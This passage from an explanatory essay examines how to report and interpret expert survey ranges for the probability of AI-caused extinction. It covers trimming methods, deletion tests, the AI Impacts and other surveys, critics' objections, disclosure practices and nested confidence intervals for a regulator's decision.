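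Broderick and colleagues recommend reading a result that fails a deletion test as less likely to hold in a somewhat different population. For a survey, that means a slightly different panel could easily have supported a different conclusion. A failed test isn't a reason to throw out the result or the influential respondents.

An analyst can also run the test in reverse by adding hypothetical answers from people who didn't give one. AI Impacts does this for the 2023 survey. About 5% of participants left before the end, and at most about 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. Even if all of them had been the least worried people in the survey, the median would have moved only to the current 45th percentile, which is also 5%. The argument doesn't extend to the 85% of researchers who never responded, because if all of them would have answered 0%, the median for the whole field would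 be 0%.

### A decision that depends on the method

A regulator might adopt a safety measure only if the lower bound on the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1%. The last two columns of the table give the smallest number of experts who would have to leave, or change their answers, to reverse that decision. The share of answers trimmed stays fixed, and the analyst rounds up when that share isn't a whole number of answers.

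| Method | Lower bound | Measure | Removals to reverse | Changed answers to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw range | 0% | rejected | 5 | 5 |
| 5% trim | 0.1% | rejected | 4 | 4 |
| 10% trim | 0.5% | rejected | 3 | 3 |
| 25% trim | 2% | adopted | 4 | 1 |
| Contamination class, ε = 0.1 | 9% | adopted | 11 | 6 |

Every row uses the same panel, so the different decisions result from the choice of method. An analyst who sends the regulator only one row has in effect made the decision for him, and she should tell him which other methods would reverse it.

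Under this rule, the trim share determines how many experts must put the risk above 1% before the regulator acts. With the raw range, all of them must. With a 10% trim, nine tenths must, and with a 25% trim, three quarters. Exactly 15 of the 20 experts do, so the regulator accepts the measure with a 25% trim, but a single changed answer would reverse that decision. The deletion test misses this weakness because removing experts also reduces the number of answers the analyst trims. It is safer to test the effect of changing answers as well as deleting them.

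The regulator should decide, ideally before anyone sees the answers, how large a majority is needed for a government to act, since this isn't a statistical question. The regulator should also decide whether the lower bound must exceed 1% or only reach it. Trim shares of 15% and 20% both give a lower bound of exactly 1%, so the regulator would reject the measure if the bound must exceed 1% and accept it if the bound only has to reach 1%.

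The contamination class looks much more stable, but mainly because its bounds depend only on the median and ε. With ε = 0.1, the regulator would act whenever the median is above 1.1%, even if nine of the 20 experts answered 0%. With this panel's median, the regulator would reject the measure only if ε were 0.9 or more.

### Other panels and other questions

The choice of panel can matter more than all of this. In February 2026, 59 people who lead work on AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25%, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Even the raw range of that panel satisfies the regulator's rule. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the lower quartile was 1%, so the range would fail the rule even after dropping a quarter of the answers at each end. Replacing one group with the other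 reverses the decision, which no trim share considered here does for either group.

Neither group is a neutral sample of informed opinion. People who consider the risk negligible rarely make a career of reducing it, and the 59 include only those who agreed to have their answers shared. AI researchers may have their own reasons for optimism, and most haven't specialised in the risks. The surveys were also more than a year apart, and only one of the questions specified a date.

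Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed a third kind of group, the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026 on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk, and Kestin then questioned him about it. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after. Among those 89, the median answer rose from the 40% to 60% interval to the 60% to 80% interval. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9% when each answer is coded as the midpoint of its interval. The audience chose to attend, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to report higher numbers afterwards.

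The effect depended on what people already knew. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the subject, nine gave a higher answer after the event and none gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts raised their answer, and two lowered theirs. An hour of discussion can move newcomers' answers considerably, so reports of surveys of newcomers should include what the respondents had just heard or read.

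The form of the question also affected the range. Kestin and Soares adapted the AI Impacts question, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded and offered seven intervals instead of a blank space. The lowest interval was "under 5%". Someone who puts the risk at 0.001% and someone who puts it at 4% would both choose it, and the midpoint method would record both as 2.5%. A raw range computed from midpoints can't go below 2.5% or above 97.5%, so it would satisfy the regulator's rule even if the whole audience thought the risk was zero.

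Some critics object to the AI Impacts questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says that "many of the questions are asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some ask respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task, and Dietterich thinks almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. He would prefer a careful analysis of each risk to a survey about how much to worry. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

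Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in the same article that there should be at least one survey on whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. In a later, fuller answer, AI Impacts says the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so few people could have joined or stayed away because of the extinction questions. Half the participants answered a question about everyday risks such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction. The median answer was 5% or 10% for each of the three wordings of the extinction question. Among people who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median was also 5%.

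This is a good answer to the charge that the result came from worried people volunteering, but a weaker one to Dietterich. All three wordings concern extinction or something equally bad, so comparing them can't show how raising the subject affects the answers. His complaint about assuming superhuman machines doesn't apply to the general extinction question, which has no such premise. A survey team could test the rest of his objection by asking a random half of the participants to describe how a catastrophe might happen, or why it wouldn't, before they give a number. AI Impacts itself lists inconsistency across framings among the survey's main weaknesses.

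### What to publish with the range

A reader needs the following information to judge a range or recompute it.

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact event and time horizon | The same people can give 0.1% for extinction this century and 30% for a wider set of disasters over a thousand years |
| Who was invited, and the response rate | Researchers and safety specialists differ more than most trimming rules do |
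| Number of answers to this question | Raw ranges widen as panels grow, and many surveys put each question to only some participants |
| Raw range | It is the only interval that covers every answer |
| Trimmed interval and trim share | Readers should know that the analyst fixed the share before seeing the answers |
| Median | It locates the panel within an interval that may be very wide |
| Any contamination class, with its centre, ε and limits | Its bounds express a reader's doubt and shouldn't pass for the panel's answers |
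| Exclusions and corrections, including zeros | One of them can determine a bound |

If the range supports a claim or a decision, the analyst should also report the result of the deletion test and, whenever possible, publish the anonymous answers so anyone can apply a different method.

The reasons for excluding responses matter as much as the number excluded. AI Impacts criticises another large survey of AI researchers for, among other things, leaving out about 20% of completed responses. Its own December 2024 round left out 23%, because those people were invited by mistake. That reason is sound, and readers can judge it only because the team reported it.

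### Nested intervals

An analyst can publish several nested intervals, each labeled with the share of the panel it covers, instead of choosing one trim share.

| Share of the panel | Interval |
|---|---|
| All 20 answers | 0% to 99% |
| Middle 90% | 0.1% to 70% |
| Middle 80% | 0.5% to 40% |
| Middle 60% | 1% to 25% |
| Middle 50% | 2% to 20% |
| Middle 30% | 5% to 10% |
| Middle 10% | 10% |

A single expert still sets each end of the outermost interval, but the label now shows how few experts gave estimates that extreme. The regulator can also see that his lower bound rises above 1% as the interval narrows from the middle 60% of estimates to the middle 50%. The labels don't give the chance that an interval contains the true probability.

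In *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, the philosophers Gärdenfors and Sahlin propose something similar for one person's beliefs. The decision maker starts with many probability distributions, some more reliable than others, and ignores those whose reliability is below a threshold she sets. A higher threshold leaves fewer distributions but is more likely to exclude the correct one. She then picks the option with the best worst-case expected result across the remaining distributions.

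In *Confidence and decision*, the decision theorist Brian Hill (2013) linked the choice of set to the stakes, so that a probability judgement must be held with more confidence to play a role in a more important decision. His *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting* (2019) represents a person's beliefs as a nested family of credal sets, with larger sets for higher levels of confidence. For example, she might judge that a ball drawn from an urn has a one-half probability of being black, whether she has seen one black ball in two draws or half a million in a million. She would bet a dollar on the judgement in either case, but she would bet a fortune on it only after the million draws.

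The experts supply the nested intervals and the regulator decides how much confidence the decision requires, which is a sensible division of work. He might use the middle half of the panel for a cheap measure that he could easily cancel, and its lower bound of 2% would satisfy his rule. If the measure were expensive and permanent, he might use the middle 90%, whose lower bound wouldn't satisfy the rule.

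However, refusing a measure against extinction is also a high-stakes decision, and choosing a larger set doesn't tell the regulator whether to favor adopting or refusing it. Hill discusses two rules that can give opposite answers. Suppose the measure would prevent the catastrophe entirely and cost 1% of what the catastrophe would cost. Under a unanimity rule, adopting the measure has to be better at every probability in the interval, so the lower bound must exceed 1%. The regulator uses this rule, with doing nothing as the default. Under the worst-case rule, he would compare a certain cost of 1% with the expected loss at the upper bound, which is at least 10% in every row of the table, so he would adopt the measure whichever interval he used.

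The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already publishes ranges with confidence labels. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) cites its findings on how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The best estimate is 3°C, and the likely range is 2.5°C to 4°C, with high confidence. The panel considers warming of less than 5°C very likely, but with only medium confidence.

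Those labels reflect the amount and quality of the evidence, while the share of a survey panel measures only agreement. Twenty experts who have all read the same weak paper might give nearly identical answers, so their nested intervals would be narrow at every level.
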